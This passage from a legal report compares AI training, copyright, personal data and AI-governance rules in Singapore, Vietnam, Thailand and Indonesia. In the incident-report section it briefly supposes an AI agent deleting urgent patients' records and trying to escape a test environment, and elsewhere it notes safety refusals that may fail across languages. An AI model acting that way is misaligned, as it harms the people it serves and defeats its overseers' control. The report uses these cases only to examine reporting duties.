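The sixth condition creates a different problem, because nobody knows a model's outputs when training begins. Suppose the Hanoi researchers release their small model with open weights, and six months later someone else uses it to run a free site that rewrites the day's news. The site's output competes with the newspaper's. On a literal reading, the original training would no longer meet Article 37a. The newspaper's reservation, which had no effect when the researchers made their copies, would then apply to them.

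Two lawyers from Baker McKenzie's Vietnamese affiliate, commenting on a draft of the decree in Vietnam Investment Review, called this condition practically impossible to verify at the time of training. BSA wanted to delete it. BSA argued that each work is mixed with a vast amount of other material and that developers have little control over what users ask for. If an output is too similar to a protected work, the owner can already sue over the output.

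That answer doesn't cover every harm. Stephens argues that an output which displaces the original harms the author even if it copies nothing, and ordinary infringement law would not cover it. Under American fair use, market harm is only one factor, whereas in Vietnam it can defeat the exception on its own. The government could make the condition workable by asking whether the developer could reasonably have expected its system to replace the works, a test the decree does not contain.

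### Is the decree stricter than the law?

The statute allows training, commercial or not, that does not unreasonably harm copyright owners. The decree excludes commercial training even where the harm is slight. BSA and the lawyers in Vietnam Investment Review called this inconsistent with the law. Dinh (2026) warned in *Vietnam's draft copyright decree risks undermining AI training exception* that the exception could become ineffective. In a later, milder note on the final text, Baker McKenzie still found it narrower than the policy behind the law.

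A Vietnamese decree ranks below a statute, so a developer could argue that the non-commercial condition is invalid. The government would reply that the Assembly itself made copyright works subject to government regulations. The outcome would then depend on whether a power to regulate a permission includes a power to withdraw most of it. I expect few developers to test this, since a company that wants commercial certainty can copy in Singapore instead.

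The argument for the stricter rule is that it protects creators better than a broad one would. Stephens cites an estimate that arts, entertainment and recreation employ more than 281,000 people in Vietnam and contribute US$2.12 billion to the economy. Requiring only lawful access gives these industries little protection, because a company could buy one copy of each book and train on all of them. If developers have to pay, creators gain a licensing market that can fund new work. Managing IP's *New decree strengthens Vietnam’s copyright framework in the AI era* also credits the decree with improving legal certainty. This is true of the ban on free commercial training, but not of the price or the reservation.

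The decree is a weak source of income for creators because its three articles on training do not extend to copies made abroad. A Vietnamese start-up that trains a commercial model on newspapers at home owes royalties, while a foreign rival that copied the same newspapers in Singapore can sell its chatbot in Hanoi without paying. A publisher could argue that selling the chatbot in Vietnam is itself the commercial exploitation that triggers payment, wherever the training took place. That would depart sharply from the usual rule that a country's copyright law covers only acts within its territory, and the decree does not clearly support it.

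### Thailand

Thailand's Copyright Act of 1994 has no exception for AI training. It allows copying for non-profit research or study, provided the copying does not conflict with the owner's normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate rights. A university might rely on this provision, but an AI developer copying a Bangkok newspaper's archive for a paid product could not.

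In *Copyright challenges in AI model training under Thailand’s legal framework*, Taweepon gives a strict reading of Thai law as of 2025. Unless a specific exception applies, the law presumes that training on protected works infringes copyright, and developers have to find and license each work. Owners may seek injunctions and damages, and infringers may face criminal liability. No Thai precedent settles whether some training copies are too minor to infringe.

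Taweepon, a lawyer at Tilleke & Gibbins, adds that a model trained lawfully abroad may still infringe Thai copyright once a company deploys or sells it in Thailand. If that were right, training in Singapore would not protect the Californian developer from a claim by the Bangkok newspaper. But the newspaper would still have to identify something the developer did in Thailand that copyright law restricts. Its best evidence would be a chatbot that reproduced its articles for Thai users. Without that, it would have to persuade a court that the model contains copies of them, a point on which the Munich and English courts disagreed.

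In 2025 the Thai government considered a more permissive rule. The first consultation on its AI bill included principles that would allow text and data mining for research and development, according to Global Law Experts' *AI*. The proposal drew on European law, which has one exception for research organisations and a wider one that owners can opt out of. The effect on frontier developers would depend largely on what "research and development" covers. The rule would be close to the wider European exception if the phrase included building a commercial product, but would add little to Thailand's existing research exception if it meant academic work.

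It is unclear whether the July 2026 draft of the AI bill keeps this proposal or whether a separate copyright amendment will include it. The draft's exemption for research before release covers only duties under the AI Act, so it would give the developer no defence if the newspaper sued over copying. Until Thailand enacts an exception, the 1994 Act applies.

### Indonesia

Indonesia's Copyright Law of 2014 also predates generative AI and has no exception for training. It allows copying for education and research if the user names the source in full and does not harm the author's reasonable interests. Its exception for temporary copies applies only to copies that the equipment deletes automatically, so it does not cover a stored dataset.

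Indonesian copyright law has an exception for current news, which people may take in whole or in part from news agencies, broadcasters and newspapers if they cite the source in full. The Californian developer might argue that this covers a Jakarta newspaper's archive. The argument is weak because old articles, features and opinion pieces are hardly current news, and it is hard to see how a model trained on millions of texts could cite them. Still, the exception explains why Indonesian publishers want stronger protection.

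Indonesia's House of Representatives placed a revision of the 2014 copyright law on its priority list for 2025. Disputes over music royalties drove much of that effort, and press organisations asked legislators to protect journalistic works explicitly. It remains unsettled whether the revision will permit AI training, and whether developers will have to pay creators or the press for it. A 2024 presidential regulation requires digital platforms to support journalism, for example through paid licences or revenue sharing. It applies to platforms that handle news, and does not clearly cover a company that has only trained a model on news.

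### The four countries compared

The table covers the law in force and leaves out proposals.

| | Singapore | Vietnam | Thailand | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a developer train commercially without permission? | Yes, with lawful access and other conditions | Not under the exception; Article 37c mentions only royalties, so the need for permission is open to some argument | No exception | No exception |
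| Can owners block training with a rights reservation? | No; robots.txt is voluntary | Yes in form, but not against a use that meets Article 37a | No special rule; owners' permission is already necessary | No special rule; owners' permission is already necessary |
| Does the law void contract terms that ban training? | Yes | No such rule in Decree 134 | No AI-specific rule | No AI-specific rule |
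| Must the developer pay? | Not for training; owners can charge for access | Royalties once the use is commercial; no rate for training in Decree 134 | By agreement with each owner | By agreement with each owner |
| Must the developer keep records of training data? | No duty under the exception | Yes, and it must give information to authorities on request | No AI-specific copyright duty | No AI-specific copyright duty |

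## Personal data and cross-border transfer rules

The right to copy a text does not give a developer free use of the personal information in it. If the Californian developer saves a Hanoi newspaper's archive in Singapore, the copyright exception covers the articles, but personal data law gives the shopkeepers, patients and defendants named in them rights over information about them. That law applies when a model is trained on web pages that mention people or on users' conversations, and again when someone in the region types a message and the company sends it to a server abroad for an answer.

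All four countries have a general personal data law that can bind a company with no local office. Indonesia's covers foreign organisations that process Indonesian citizens' data inside or outside the country, according to ABNR's *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). Vietnam's law also depends on citizenship, and covers foreign companies abroad that handle the data of Vietnamese citizens or of certain residents of Vietnamese origin with no settled nationality, according to *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, 2025). A French citizen in Hanoi who uses an American chatbot therefore seems to fall outside it. Since the chatbot's developer rarely knows its users' citizenship, it would have to treat everyone in Vietnam as covered.

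These laws divide responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. The Californian developer is the controller for its own chatbot. When a Bangkok bank builds an assistant on the developer's model, the bank is normally the controller and the developer the processor.

| | Singapore | Vietnam | Thailand | Indonesia |
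|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing act | Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | Law on Personal Data Protection, in force since 1 January 2026, alongside the Data Law, in force since 1 July 2025 | Personal Data Protection Act 2019, fully in force since 1 June 2022 | Personal Data Protection Law 2022, with Government Regulation 33 of 2026 |
| Legal bases for training | Consent, or exceptions for public data, business improvement, research and legitimate interests | Consent, with narrow exceptions | Seven bases, including consent, research and legitimate interests | Six bases, including consent and legitimate interests |
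| Conditions for sending data abroad | The recipient must be bound to comparable protection | An impact dossier, filed with the Ministry of Public Security | An adequate destination, safeguards, or an exception such as consent | An adequate destination, then safeguards, then consent in narrow cases |
| Duty to store data locally | None in the Act | Domestic companies always; foreign companies after a ministerial order | None in the Act | No general duty for private companies |
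| Maximum fine | S$1 million, or 10% of turnover in Singapore if higher | 5% of the previous year's revenue for transfer violations; 10 times the proceeds for selling data; VND 3 billion for most others | 5 million baht per administrative violation | 2% of annual revenue |
| Enforcement | Regulator issues fines | Schedule of fines since 19 August 2026 | Regulator issues fines | Independent authority not yet created in September 2026 |

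### Training on web pages

Singapore's Act lets organisations collect and use publicly available personal data without consent. If the copyright exception covers an open news page, developers can therefore usually collect the personal data on it without consent too. This is less clear for paywalled pages, because their contents may not be generally available to the public.

Thailand and Indonesia both let a company process personal data on the basis of its legitimate interests, provided it weighs them against the person's rights. A developer could argue that training a useful model is such an interest. The argument is weaker for sensitive information such as health or religion, for which Thai law generally requires explicit consent. The official notes to Indonesia's Regulation 33 give security monitoring, health and safety, and crime prevention as examples of legitimate interests (Rajah &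 Tann Asia, *PDP Law Updates*, 2026), but none of these resembles training a commercial chatbot.

Indonesia also requires a company that collects personal data indirectly, including from public sources, to notify the people concerned within 30 business days. A developer that crawls the web could hardly comply, because it would have to identify everyone named in billions of pages and find a way to contact them. It could publish a general notice on its website, but many of those people would have no reason to look there.

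Vietnam poses the most basic problem because its law does not recognize legitimate interests as a basis for processing personal data. According to Shivhare and colleagues, a company needs consent unless it is protecting someone in an urgent case, responding to an emergency or security threat, assisting state functions, performing a contract, or acting in another case prescribed by law. A shopkeeper whose phone number appears in an article, for example, has no contract with the AI developer that collects it and has not consented to its use.

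Article 10 of the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 356/2025/ND-CP implementation of Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025) entitles organisations to use personal data to develop AI systems, but only if they comply with the rules on personal data protection, which require consent.

The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) sets a fine of VND 500 million to 800 million for unlawfully using technical means to collect basic data on 5,000 or more people, or sensitive data on 1,000 or more. That is about US$18,800 to US$30,200 at the rate used in DFDL's *Vietnam* (2026). A crawl of Vietnamese news sites would quickly pass both thresholds.

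A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but the decree also provides for an order to destroy the data irrecoverably. Even after deleting a dataset, the developer cannot easily remove one shopkeeper's details from a model trained on it. Decree 356 separately protects anything an AI system infers that helps identify a person, so the model's answers about the shopkeeper can still be personal data after the dataset is deleted.

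The ministry would struggle to enforce such an order against a crawl run from abroad. Decree 330 covers foreign organisations that handle Vietnamese citizens' data, but it punishes violations committed on Vietnamese territory. The developer would argue that it collected the data in Oregon, and the ministry would reply that the crawled server was in Hanoi. The ministry also has only one year after a violation ends to impose a penalty, though keeping the dataset may be a continuing violation.

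### Training on conversations

A developer has more options with its own users, because it can ask for their consent, though in Singapore it may not need to. Yuen Law's *The New PDPC Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* describes a business-improvement exception that lets a company use personal data without consent to develop or enhance a product. The exception also covers sharing within a corporate group, so a Singapore subsidiary could pass chats to its Californian parent if the parent is bound to protect them to a comparable standard.

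The exception in Singapore's Act applies only if the company cannot reasonably achieve its purpose without data that identifies people, and if a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. The first condition is difficult for language model developers, because a model can learn how people phrase questions without data on who asked them. A developer could remove names and account numbers first, but a long conversation may still identify its writer through details of a job or an illness. Singapore also has a research exception, but it requires a clear public benefit, so it suits an academic study better than a subscription product.

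The *Advisory Guidelines on use of Personal Data* (2024) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission explain how the exceptions apply to systems that make recommendations and decisions. They do not address generative AI, which the regulator was still studying, according to Data Protection Report's *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data* (2024). A chatbot developer can therefore only argue from the guidelines by analogy.

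Thailand's regulator released draft guidelines on AI and personal data on 17 February 2026 and took comments for eight days. The guidelines will not be binding, but Tilleke & Gibbins (2026) treats them as a sign of what the regulator expects. According to Kosada Law, the draft makes a company that puts customer data into a tool such as ChatGPT the controller of that data, and the company cannot blame the AI for a violation. The vendor is generally a processor, but it may become a controller if it uses the data to retrain its own models. It would then need its own legal basis, and a bank using the tool would have to explain to its customers why it had shared their questions about debt with a software company. The simplest way for the bank to protect itself is a contract that forbids the vendor from training on its data.

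### A chat from Hanoi

If a user in Vietnam asks a chatbot how to manage her diabetes, her message contains health information, which Vietnamese law treats as sensitive. Decree 356 also classes records of a person's behaviour on online services as sensitive, so the chatbot provider's usage log may qualify even if she asks only about the weather.

If the developer processes the message in Oregon, it has to do the following:

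- **Answering:** The developer can rely on its contract with her, but must tell her that it processes sensitive data. It must also notify her of the automated processing, explain how the algorithm works and let her opt out.
- **Training:** It needs separate consent, which she must give actively. It cannot set consent as the default or refuse to serve her because she declines.
- **Sending the message abroad:** It must tell her who will receive the data and why. Decree 330 also punishes a company that fails to ensure consent to the purpose of the transfer, so a careful developer would ask for it.
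- **Processing dossier:** Within 60 days of starting to process personal data, it must file an impact assessment with the Ministry of Public Security.
- **Transfer dossier:** Within 60 days of the first transfer, it must file a second assessment with a copy of the contract between the sender and the recipient.

A developer files one transfer dossier for its whole period of operation. It must update the dossier every six months if the purposes or the parties change, and within 10 days for some changes, such as a reorganisation. The ministry has 15 days to decide whether a dossier meets the requirements. The filing deadline runs from the first transfer, so the developer can launch before filing.

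The dossier must describe the company's storage systems, security measures, data flows and procedures for passing data to others. Shivhare and colleagues contrast Vietnam's system with the European Union's, where independent authorities enforce data protection law. In Vietnam, the ministry that enforces it also handles cybersecurity and public order. A developer may therefore hesitate to give the ministry details of its systems, even if it has nothing to hide about how it treats users.

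The Data Law could add further requirements through its extra controls on "core" and "important" data, which the government classifies by its potential effect on matters such as national security and the economy. A single question about diabetes is unlikely to qualify, but a large store of civil servants' conversations might. Under the personal data law, companies that have already assessed a transfer do not have to repeat the assessment under other data laws. However, Shivhare and colleagues note that draft decrees under the Data Law make it unclear whether this exemption covers personal data that is also core or important.

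If the woman withdraws her consent to training, the company has two working days to respond and 15 days to stop using her data, or longer if a contractor holds it. If she asks for deletion, it has 20 days. The company can meet both deadlines for stored chats and future training runs, but it has no comparable procedure for a model already trained on her messages.

### A chat from Jakarta

If a user in Jakarta sends the same question, Indonesia's data protection law applies, which is modelled on Europe's. The developer has more freedom to choose its legal basis for processing the message but less certainty about sending it abroad.

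To answer a user's message, the developer can rely on a contract that explains why it needs the data, what rights the user has and what happens if it cannot process the data. To train on the message, it needs consent or a documented assessment of its legitimate interests. It cannot get this consent through its terms of service, because the notes to Regulation 33 treat consent bundled with terms and conditions as ambiguous, according to Relevant Audience (2026). It also has to prepare an impact assessment, because the notes name AI as a new technology that triggers one. Rajah & Tann Asia describe no general duty to file this assessment with the state, whereas Vietnam has such a duty.

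The transfer is where the Indonesian rules break down. The regulation offers three routes in order:

1. The data protection authority has put the destination on a list of countries with adequate protection.
2. The company uses appropriate safeguards, such as standard contract clauses issued by the authority or internal group rules that it has approved.
3. The user consents, but only to a one-off transfer that involves a limited number of people, with a risk assessment and notice to the authority.

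The authority did not exist in September 2026, as The Star's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026) reported, so there was no official list and nobody to issue the clauses or approve group rules. Consent cannot replace these mechanisms, because a chatbot transfers data continuously for millions of people. The developer's best argument is that the regulation only gives examples of appropriate safeguards, so a well-drafted contract between its own companies should suffice until official clauses appear. This reading is reasonable, but no authority has confirmed it.

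Indonesia has also promised in a trade agreement to recognise the United States as having adequate data protection, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* explains. That recognition would let the Californian developer use the first route, but would not help a Chinese laboratory that processed the same message in Beijing.

The problem becomes pressing on 16 January 2027, when companies can first face administrative sanctions under the regulation. Rajah & Tann Asia consider the regulation in force since 16 July 2026, with a six-month transition, while Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain*, gives the January date as its entry into force. Under either reading, the man in Jakarta's chats go abroad under the company's own contracts and notices.

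### Keeping data in the country

Data localisation is a separate duty from the transfer rules, so a company with a complete transfer dossier may still have to keep a copy of its users' data inside the country.

Vietnam has the strongest rule, but it applies differently to local and foreign companies. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026), in force since 19 August 2026, requires domestic companies to store users' personal information in Vietnam, along with account names, usage times, card details, email addresses, phone numbers and recent login addresses. A foreign company in the listed sectors, which include online applications, has to do so only if someone has used its service to break cybersecurity law and the company has failed to comply with three written requests for cooperation within six months. The Minister of Public Security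 then issues a decision, and the company has 12 months to store the data and open a branch or representative office.

The developer can therefore serve users in Vietnam from abroad for as long as it cooperates with the cybersecurity police. In practice, the rule helps the state press for cooperation more than it controls where data is stored. The decree's list of covered data does not expressly include the text of conversations, and the decree does not forbid keeping copies abroad. But the company must be able to retrieve the local data promptly when an authority asks, which probably concerns a developer more than the cost of the servers.

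The stricter localisation rule can affect the developer through its Vietnamese customers. If a Hanoi bank builds an assistant on the developer's model, the bank must keep its own users' listed data in Vietnam, and it will prefer a supplier whose service allows this. Decree 356 also requires a licence to sell personal data processing services, including processing with AI. Shivhare and colleagues report that the head of the department in charge must be a Vietnamese citizen who lives permanently in Vietnam. If the ministry applied that condition to foreign suppliers of AI models, they would need a local team to serve Vietnamese businesses, even without a localisation order.

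In Indonesia, the main constraints come from sector-specific rules. Banks need approval before they process customer data abroad, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Indonesia*. A developer selling to an Indonesian bank may therefore have to wait for the regulator's approval as well as the bank's.

### What developers have changed

Developers now offer regional storage, mostly to organisations that pay for it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that business, education and API customers could store their data at rest in Japan, India, Singapore or South Korea. The offer did not cover ordinary subscribers. Data sent from Vietnam or Indonesia to be stored in Singapore is also still subject to those countries' transfer rules, because it is stored abroad. The choice of locations suggests that OpenAI was following large business markets rather than the strictest localisation rules in Southeast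 Asia.

Training defaults moved in the opposite direction from Vietnamese law in 2025. Anthropic had not previously trained on consumer chats by default, but in August it announced that it would train on them if users allowed it, and its notice to existing users had the permission already switched on. OpenAI also trained on consumer conversations unless users turned the setting off. Both companies excluded business customers' data by default. These policies applied worldwide and were in place before Vietnam's law took effect in January 2026. A pre-selected permission is hard to reconcile with that law's ban on default consent. If a developer gave Vietnamese users a separate setting that was initially off, that would be good evidence that the law had changed its behaviour.

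### Fines and enforcement

Decree 330 considerably narrows the 5% fine in Vietnam's law. The percentage applies to revenue in the Vietnamese market, not worldwide revenue, and percentage fines are reserved for serious cases, such as a company that sends data abroad without a dossier and then leaks the data of at least 10,000 citizens. Defying an order to stop transfers can also bring a percentage fine if it harms national security. A developer that earned US$40 million in Vietnam, transferred data without a dossier and leaked 500,000 people's chats would owe 2% to 3%, or US$800,000 to US$1.2 million.

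If no data leaks, the maximum fines for filing neither dossier, using default consent and failing to get consent for the transfer total only VND 230 million (about US$8,700). But the ministry can also order a company to stop sending data abroad until it has completed its transfer dossier, which would effectively shut down a chatbot in Vietnam if it runs on foreign servers.

Indonesia's fine of 2% of revenue could be much larger than the fines in Singapore or Thailand. Rajah & Tann Asia explains that revenue means gross income, not profit. If the authority counted worldwide revenue, a developer with US$20 billion a year could be fined US$400 million. Singapore's 10% limit applies only to turnover in Singapore, and Thailand's 5 million baht fine is the same small amount as in its draft AI Act.

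Singapore and Thailand have longer records of enforcement than Vietnam and Indonesia. In 2019 Singapore's regulator fined the IT provider for its public health system S$750,000 after hackers took the data of 1.5 million patients. Thailand's regulator issued fines in 2024 and 2025 and monitors websites with a tool called Eagle Eye, according to Kosada Law's *Thailand PDPA Enforcement Escalates* (2026). Recording Law's *Thailand Data Privacy Laws* (2026) reports that the regulator had recorded 2,672 complaints by January 2026, many of them about companies that collected too much data or had no legal basis for collecting it. Scraping for AI training could easily prompt either kind of complaint.

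Indonesia's communications ministry enforces the country's personal data law in the meantime. In July 2026 the ministry announced a presidential regulation to create an independent authority, which Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Regulation establishing independent Personal Data Protection Authority* (2026) lists as under deliberation. PPC Land's *Indonesia's data law faces court test* questions how independent the authority would be, since it would report through the ministry that supervises the digital sector. The delay both helps and hurts developers, because the same body would have the power to fine them and the job of approving their transfers.

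As of early December 2026, none of the four countries appears to have fined a frontier developer under its personal data law. The nearest case involves World, an iris-scanning identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2025 Thailand's regulator ordered World to stop collecting scans and delete those of about 1.2 million people. World does not train frontier models, and its operators scanned people in person in Thailand, so the order was much easier to enforce than one against a web crawler operating from abroad. Vietnam's schedule of fines is less than four months old, so the lack of a case there is little evidence of how the ministry will use it.

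## Vietnam's AI law and the foreign model maker

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence applies to the Californian developer because of what it offers to people in Vietnam, whereas copyright and personal data law apply because of what it copies and whose information it holds. The AI law, which LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) translates in full, has been in force since 1 March 2026. It borrows many concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026), but leaves most of the detail to the government. Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, sets out the procedures, and the Prime Minister's Decision 33, in effect since 15 August, lists the systems that count as high-risk.

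### Which foreign companies it covers

The law covers foreign organisations "involved in AI-related activities in Vietnam", which include research, development, provision, deployment and use. It is unclear whether a company that serves Vietnamese customers from abroad is active in Vietnam. An October 2025 draft, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Quốc hội, 2025), expressly covered activities that affect users in Vietnam, but the National Assembly (Quốc hội) left those words out of the final law.

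The law firm Atsumi & Sakai considers it an open question whether Vietnam's AI law covers systems developed entirely abroad (*Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Dang and Thai read the law as covering them (*Need-to-know aspects ahead of AI law*). Their reading is safer for developers to plan on. Article 14 requires some foreign providers to appoint a contact point or open an office in Vietnam, which would be pointless if the law covered only companies that already had one.

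The law applies to activities in Vietnam, so it covers training a model in Hanoi but not in Oregon. The October draft exempted purely internal training and testing, but the final law exempts only defence, security and cipher work. This change has limited effect because most of the law's duties begin when a provider puts a system into service.

### Models and systems

The provision that matters most to frontier developers is in Article 6 of Decree 142, which Nam Dương reproduces in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* Providers must classify AI systems by risk, but the classification does not apply to an AI model unless it is a component of a specific system.

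The Californian developer therefore has nothing to classify in Vietnam when it finishes training a new model. If it puts the model into its own chatbot, it must classify the chatbot, while a Hanoi bank that builds an assistant on the model and offers it under the bank's name must classify that assistant.

The API the bank uses to reach the model is harder to classify. The law defines an AI system broadly enough to include a hosted model that receives text and returns answers. The developer would argue that it is selling access to a model, and that a specific system exists only once a customer has built one. The developer's argument seems better, because otherwise every hosted model would be a system and the exemption would cover little more than downloadable files.

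The exemption leaves much of what distinguishes a frontier developer outside the risk rules. Vietnam sets no threshold for the size of a training run. A developer need not test a model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping someone make a weapon, and need not protect its parameters from theft. It can use a powerful model internally abroad without telling anyone in Vietnam. A National Assembly draft from early October still defined a risk arising from general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on the companies that make these models.

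Some of Vietnam's law still applies to model makers. The law defines a developer as anyone who designs, trains or fine-tunes all or part of a model or system and directly controls the technical methods, training data or parameters. A developer must not use data unlawfully in training, or develop a system for purposes such as exploiting vulnerable people. It must also help contain serious incidents by fixing, suspending or recalling the system and notifying the authorities. Recalling an open-weight model after its release would be nearly impossible.

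There is a reasonable case for regulating AI systems rather than models. Vietnam has no frontier developer to inspect, and its officials can see how a bank uses a model far more easily than how a company in California trained it. The exemption also spares Vietnamese companies and universities that are building their own models.

The main objection is that a flaw in one model can appear in thousands of Vietnamese products at once. Each provider classifies its own product, and few of them could test the underlying model for dangerous abilities. Vietnam can partly rely on testing by other governments and model developers. But those testers may work mostly in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Vietnamese.

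### What each risk level requires

Under Decree 142, a system is high-risk if it is on the Prime Minister's list. A system not on the list is medium-risk if it could confuse, influence or manipulate users because they do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Every other system is low-risk.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification dossier | Not required | Required | Required |
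| Notice to the Ministry of Science and Technology before launch | Not required; publishing basic information is encouraged | Required | Required |
| Conformity assessment | No | No | Yes, by the provider or, for some systems, an outside body |
| Contact in Vietnam for a foreign provider | No | No | Legal contact point; an office or authorised representative if outside certification is mandatory |
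| Supervision | After incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it | Reports, sample tests or independent assessment | Periodic inspection, and inspection after signs of a violation |

The provider classifies its own system and is legally responsible for classifying it correctly. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes the dossier that providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems prepare. The dossier covers the system's purpose, setting, users, main input data and risk controls. If the system uses personal data, the provider can reuse the impact assessment it prepared under data protection law.

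The provider then declares the result on a government portal, which automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation. Officials don't approve the system first. If they later find a discrepancy or a dishonest declaration, they can demand a new classification or more documents, or suspend the system's use.

High-risk providers must also run a risk management system, control the quality of their data, keep logs and design the system so that people can intervene. The conformity assessment checks these requirements before launch and again after significant changes. A provider that needs an outside assessor may have trouble finding one. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) reported in May that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to assess systems.

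#### Source code and parameters

The law protects a frontier developer's most valuable secret, its model's parameters, fairly well in routine filings. Providers need not disclose source code, detailed algorithms, parameters or trade secrets in their explanations to the authorities. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 also generally excludes raw training data from the dossier and limits it to information that the provider lawfully has and controls. So the Hanoi bank does not have to obtain the Californian company's parameters for its own filing.

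The protection is weaker during an inspection. Article 28 requires companies to provide technical dossiers, logs, training data and other information needed to find the cause of a violation or incident. Article 31 requires officials to keep source code and algorithms confidential, which implies that officials may sometimes receive them. A developer could object that a request was disproportionate, since the law limits officials to information necessary for their purpose.

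#### Marking and disclosure

Every provider must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. It must also put machine-readable marks, such as metadata or a digital watermark, on the audio, images and video its system generates. The marking duty does not cover text.

Deployers have a separate duty to tell the public about certain AI-generated content. For example, a Hanoi news site must visibly label any AI-generated video of a real politician that it publishes, and give notice when AI-generated text could mislead readers about real events or people. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* lists exemptions for technical editing, internal use, research and testing, and correcting, summarising or translating text without distorting it.

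VCI Legal believes the labelling and marking rules have applied since 1 May 2026, with no grace period. But the law gives systems that were already operating on 1 March at least a year to comply, so the developer of an older image generator could argue that it has until March 2027.

#### Incident reports

If a clinic in Da Nang uses the developer's AI agent to manage appointments and the agent deletes the records of patients waiting for urgent treatment, this is probably a serious incident. That category includes severe harm to health, major property damage, serious infringement of people's rights and severe disruption of essential services.

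After confirming an incident, the provider must file a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is an emergency or out of control, and otherwise within five working days. Viet An Law notes that the provider must confirm the incident as soon as it has enough initial information, without waiting for a full investigation. The provider must then report on the remedy within 15 days of the preliminary report. Reporting is not an admission of fault. If nobody can reach the provider, the clinic must report instead.

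These deadlines are looser than in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). But a developer with no staff in Vietnam would still need a way for Vietnamese customers to reach its safety team at any hour. Vietnam's other reporting rules continue to apply, so if the incident involved the patients' personal data, the developer might also have to file under data protection law.

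The law defines a serious incident as one that causes, or is likely to cause, significant damage, but Viet An Law's summary of the decree mentions only incidents that have caused harm. It is therefore unclear whether the developer would have to report an agent that nearly deleted the records. If the same agent tried to escape from a test environment in California, the developer would have no duty to tell Vietnamese authorities, because the test was not an activity in Vietnam.

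### The high-risk list

LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the list, which has 46 entries in six sectors: 

- 31 in transport, most of them about aircraft or airports
- 7 in ethnic affairs and religion
- 3 in education
- 2 in healthcare
- 2 in banking
- 1 in judicial proceedings

An entry applies only to systems that meet its conditions. The most common condition is that the system makes or carries out a decision without human review. For example, an AI system that clears aircraft to land is high-risk if it operates without a controller's approval. A system that allocates airport slots is high-risk if no coordinator can review its decisions, but not if it only makes recommendations.

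This condition targets cases where a mistake takes effect before anyone can catch it. It is also easy for companies to avoid, because adding an approval step can take a system off the list. The step may provide little protection if an employee has 20 seconds for each case and nearly always accepts the machine's answer. The banking entry requires "independent approval", which should exclude a click made only as a formality, but Decision 33 does not specify how much checking that approval involves.

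The list is also narrow. It omits hiring, and its healthcare entries cover only surgical robots and similar machines, not chatbots that give medical advice. No entry depends on a model's general abilities, so the ability to break into a power company's network would not make a model high-risk. A program that closes runways automatically would be high-risk even if it were much weaker.

Providers can assess 40 of the 46 systems themselves or hire an assessor. The other six need outside certification. Four make or carry out decisions about ethnic policy, benefits or religion, one is a robot that treats patients without confirmation at each step, and one identifies people by their biometric data for court cases. A frontier developer is unlikely to sell any of these under its own name, so it probably won't need the office or authorised representative required for systems that need certification.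 The government also dropped a local operations requirement from the draft decree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### One model in three products

#### A general chatbot

The Californian developer is the provider of its own chatbot, which is not on the high-risk list and so is either medium-risk or low-risk. The test for deciding between the two is awkward to apply. The law already requires the chatbot to be recognisable as AI, so a provider that complies can argue that its users are not confused and that the chatbot is low-risk. But the test also covers confusion about content, and a user can send the chatbot's pictures or articles to people who don't know where they came from.

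Atsumi & Sakai call the test broad and suggest looking at whether a system imitates people, interacts directly with users or serves the public. A general chatbot does at least two of these things. The developer would be wise to classify it as medium-risk, because that would add only a dossier and an online notice, with no need for a conformity assessment or a contact point.

How often a developer must repeat this work is less clear. A provider must review its classification when a significant change alters the system's risks. Frontier developers replace the model inside a chatbot several times a year while keeping the product's name. A slightly better model probably wouldn't require a review, but one that can operate a user's computer might. The developer makes the initial judgment because it classifies its own system.

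#### A study aid

Suppose the developer adds a study mode that follows Vietnam's school curriculum, and two million pupils use it. Decision 33 lists systems that provide automated content for self-study under the curriculum, use learning content from uncontrolled data, and operate on a large scale with possible systemic or widespread effects on learners. Human review is not part of this entry, so hiring teachers to check some of the answers would not clearly take the study mode off the list.

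The result depends on what "uncontrolled" data means. If it includes the web pages the developer trained the model on, almost any large tutoring product built on a general language model would be high-risk. If it means only the material the product uses to prepare lessons, the developer could restrict the study mode to approved textbooks and avoid the list. The entry refers to "learning content input data", which fits the narrower meaning somewhat better.

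If the study mode is high-risk, the developer can do the conformity assessment itself but must appoint a legal contact point in Vietnam. If a Hanoi start-up builds the same product on the developer's model and sells it under its own name, the start-up has these duties instead. The entry probably does not apply if pupils use the ordinary chatbot for homework, because the chatbot does not provide lessons under the curriculum.

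A different entry would apply if a school used the model to mark examinations and the marks officially counted towards pupils' results.

#### Loan approval in a bank

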